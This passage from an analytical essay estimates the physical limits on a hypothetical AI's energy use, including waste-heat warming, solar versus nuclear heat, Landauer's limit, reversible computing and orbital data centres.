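Adding 2 watts increases the heat by about 0.8%. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the absolute temperature has to rise by only a quarter of that, or 0.2%, about 0.6°C.

That is probably too low, as Balbi and Lingam acknowledge, because the formula assumes the atmosphere stays the same. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which adds about 3.9 watts per square metre, would eventually warm the Earth by 3°C. The last column applies the same ratio to waste heat.

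| Added heat (TW) | Watts per square metre | Warming, simple formula | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.04 | 0.01°C | 0.03°C |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.6°C | 1.5°C |
| 6,000 | 11.8 | 3.5°C | 9°C |

This warming would add to the warming from greenhouse gases. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of about 6°C could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. With feedbacks, around 4,000 TW of added heat would cause that much warming.

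The limit would be less strict for an AI that didn't care about living things, since chips can run at temperatures that would kill us. An AI that did care could try to cool the planet, for example by reflecting an extra 1% of incoming sunlight. That would more than offset 1,000 TW of heat, but it could also change rainfall and harm crops.

### Why solar power adds less heat than nuclear power

A fission or fusion plant releases energy that would otherwise stay in its fuel. If it turns a third of that energy into electricity, each watt of electricity adds 3 watts of heat to the Earth, 2 at the plant and 1 at the data centre. An AI that kept its added heat below 1,000 TW could then generate at most about 330 TW of nuclear electricity.

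Solar panels use sunlight that the ground would mostly have absorbed anyway. They add heat only if they are darker than the ground they cover:

*added heat per watt of electricity = (share of light the ground reflects − share the panel reflects) ÷ panel efficiency*

Suppose the ground reflects 20% of sunlight, and a solar panel reflects 5% and turns 20% into electricity. Each watt of electricity then adds 0.75 watts of heat. In a pale desert that reflects 35%, each watt adds 1.5 watts of heat, which is still half as much as the nuclear plant does.

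Balbi and Lingam's formula gives at most 0.3 watts. They call the result a lower bound because the formula counts all the sunlight that panels absorb as usable power.

Even solar power would eventually reach the heat limit. If each watt of solar electricity adds 0.75 watts of heat, Binder's 6,000 TW would add about 4,500 TW of heat and warm the Earth by nearly 7°C, including climate feedbacks.

### Whether AI is already close to the heat limit

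Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, heat will become the main limit on AI in the coming decades. Their timing is plausible if growth does continue. Data centres' power use would rise from 55 gigawatts to 1,000 terawatts in 14 years if it doubled every year. The same rise would take 24 years at 50% a year, the growth rate of AI-focused data centres in 2025, and 62 years at 17%, the rate for all data centres.

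Their claim that the Earth already radiates heat at close to its maximum capacity, with only a thin margin left, is much less convincing. The Earth radiates more as it warms, by about 1.3 watts per square metre for each degree if feedbacks are included. All the world's data centres add about 0.0001 watts per square metre, some 33,000 times less than greenhouse gases trap.

Zhu and Zhu also warn that ecosystems could collapse suddenly once heat passes some threshold. That could happen, but they don't give a value for the threshold, so we can't use their warning to work out how much computing would be too much.

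Wind and solar power add little new heat because they use energy already flowing through the Earth's system, although dark panels absorb extra sunlight. Fossil fuels and nuclear power both release new heat, but the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels causes much more warming than the heat from burning them. The carbon dioxide that people have added to the air traps about 2.4 watts per square metre, over 60 times the heat from all present energy use.

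Zhu and Zhu hope that AI could offset its own heat by making the rest of the economy less wasteful. In their example, using tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing to find better routes for cargo ships saves tens of thousands of tons of fuel. A ton of fuel oil contains about 11,000 kWh, so the ships would save roughly 10,000 times as much energy as the computing used. But people use only 19 TW, so even eliminating all of that use would offset only 19 TW of AI. Zhu and Zhu expect AI's energy demand to overtake the savings if nobody restrains it.

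### What happens when expansion stops

A higher limit on energy use wouldn't delay the end of rapid growth for long. If an AI reached 1,000 TW and its energy use kept doubling every year, within seven years it would need as much power as the Earth absorbs from sunlight. Balbi and Lingam find that energy use growing by just 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

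Growth would probably slow as the AI used up the best land and the most accessible materials. If the growth rate falls in proportion to the room left below the ceiling, the formula for the energy split, with the main-case payback times and lifetimes, gives these shares.

| Power supply compared with the ceiling | Growth rate per year | Share for computing |
|---|---|---|
| Far below it | 0.69 | 21% |
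| 50% | 0.35 | 53% |
| 90% | 0.07 | 82% |
| 100% | 0 | 91% |

If the AI doubled in size every year and then suddenly stopped growing, building would have taken about 79% of all the energy it had used by then. After about one year at full size, computing would have used more energy in total than building, because most of the building would have happened in the last few doublings.

### More computation from each joule

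An AI that couldn't get more power could still make its chips more efficient. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Google's TPU v6e uses 0.86 kWh for a billion billion operations, or about 3 × 10⁻¹² joules each. That is about a billion times Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, but each operation erases many bits. If it erases 1,000, the v6e uses about a million times the minimum. The best chips of 2026 are probably a few times more efficient, so they would still use hundreds of thousands of times the minimum.

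If chips kept getting three times more efficient every four years, as Google's did from 2020 to 2024, a millionfold improvement would take 50 years. A superintelligence might improve them faster. But ordinary chips couldn't reach the limit, because random thermal motion would constantly flip their bits. If reliable chips needed 100 times the minimum energy, they could still become 10,000 times more efficient than the v6e, which would increase computation about as much as doubling the power supply 13 times.

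Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer could in principle use less energy per operation than the limit, provided it ran slowly enough. An ordinary AND gate turns two bits into one, so its output often doesn't reveal what the inputs were. A reversible computer keeps enough information to recover them. It calculates an answer, copies it, then runs the calculation backwards to clear its memory without erasing anything. The technology is still experimental.

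Reversible chips, like ordinary ones, would use less electricity per computation if they ran more slowly, but the AI would need more of them. In typical reversible designs, a chip running at half speed draws a quarter of the power, so the AI could run four times as many chips on the same electricity and do twice as much computation.

Suppose a reversible chip takes as much energy to make as today's chips, draws the same power at full speed and lasts five years. An AI of constant size would get the most computation by running such chips at about a quarter of full speed. Making them would take 48% of its energy and running them another 48%. It would get about twice as much computation as at full speed. So an AI could spend nearly half its energy on making chips even after it stopped growing, because this would give it more computation.

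### Computing in orbit

Satellites could avoid the limits on land and most of the limit on heat. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission approved SpaceX's plan to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. The company must launch one by November 2033, half by 2038 and all by 2040, according to Neenan's *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). EconoTimes' *SpaceX Orders 6,000 Racks for Orbital Data Center in 2027* (2026) reports that SpaceX also plans to deploy 1 gigawatt in space.

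In *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*, an article for a trading-news site, Heffernan (2026) says the full fleet could carry 175 gigawatts of computing, or 175 kilowatts per satellite. A panel in orbit that turned a quarter of the sunlight into electricity would deliver about 340 watts per square metre, so 175 kilowatts would need a strip about 70 metres long and 7 metres wide. This fits the satellite length of 70 to 75 metres that Szondy (2026) reports in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*.

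The fleet would draw about three times as much power as all the world's data centres averaged in 2025, but still less than 0.02% of 1,000 TW. Putting a terawatt of chips into orbit each year, roughly Musk's goal for Terafab, would take nearly 6 million such satellites a year. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* notes that even the approved plan leaves open questions about technical feasibility and crowded orbits.

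Cooling is difficult in space because there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. A flat radiator at 27°C gives off about 800 watts per square metre, counting both sides and ignoring any heat it absorbs from the Sun and Earth. One gigawatt of computing would need about 1.2 square kilometres of radiator and about 3 square kilometres of solar panels, so Zhu and Zhu's estimate of several square kilometres for gigawatts of computing is reasonable. The radiators would add weight but wouldn't make orbital computing impossible.

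Lifting a kilogram into orbit takes at least 10 kWh, but a methane rocket might use about 140 kWh. A satellite that supplies 100 watts per kilogram, as Musk's launch target for Terafab implies, would generate that 140 kWh in about two months. At 20 watts per kilogram, it would take nearly ten months.

Zhu and Zhu say an orbital data centre has to keep more heat off the Earth than its launch adds. At 100 watts per kilogram, a satellite that lasted five years would use about 30 times as much energy for computing as its launch did, so it should easily meet this requirement. Launching 10 million tons a year would emit about 275 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 0.8% of the energy sector's 2025 emissions as reported by the Energy Institute.

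If the computing were in orbit and the factories on the ground, Earth would mainly have to absorb the heat from manufacturing and launches. Suppose the chips take 0.3 years of their running energy to make, and the panels and the launch each take another two months' worth. If satellites lasted five years, maintaining each watt of computing would take about 0.13 watts for manufacturing and launches. Using 1,000 TW on Earth, the AI could maintain about 8,000 TW of computing in orbit. Nearly all the energy it used on Earth would then go into making chips and power supplies, but only because the computing had moved to space.

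Low orbit would be a bad place for such a large fleet. From 750 kilometres up, the Earth fills more than a quarter of the sky, so it would absorb much of the heat from the panels and radiators. The AI would have to put most of the satellites much farther away. To keep growing after that, it would need to move its factories into space too.
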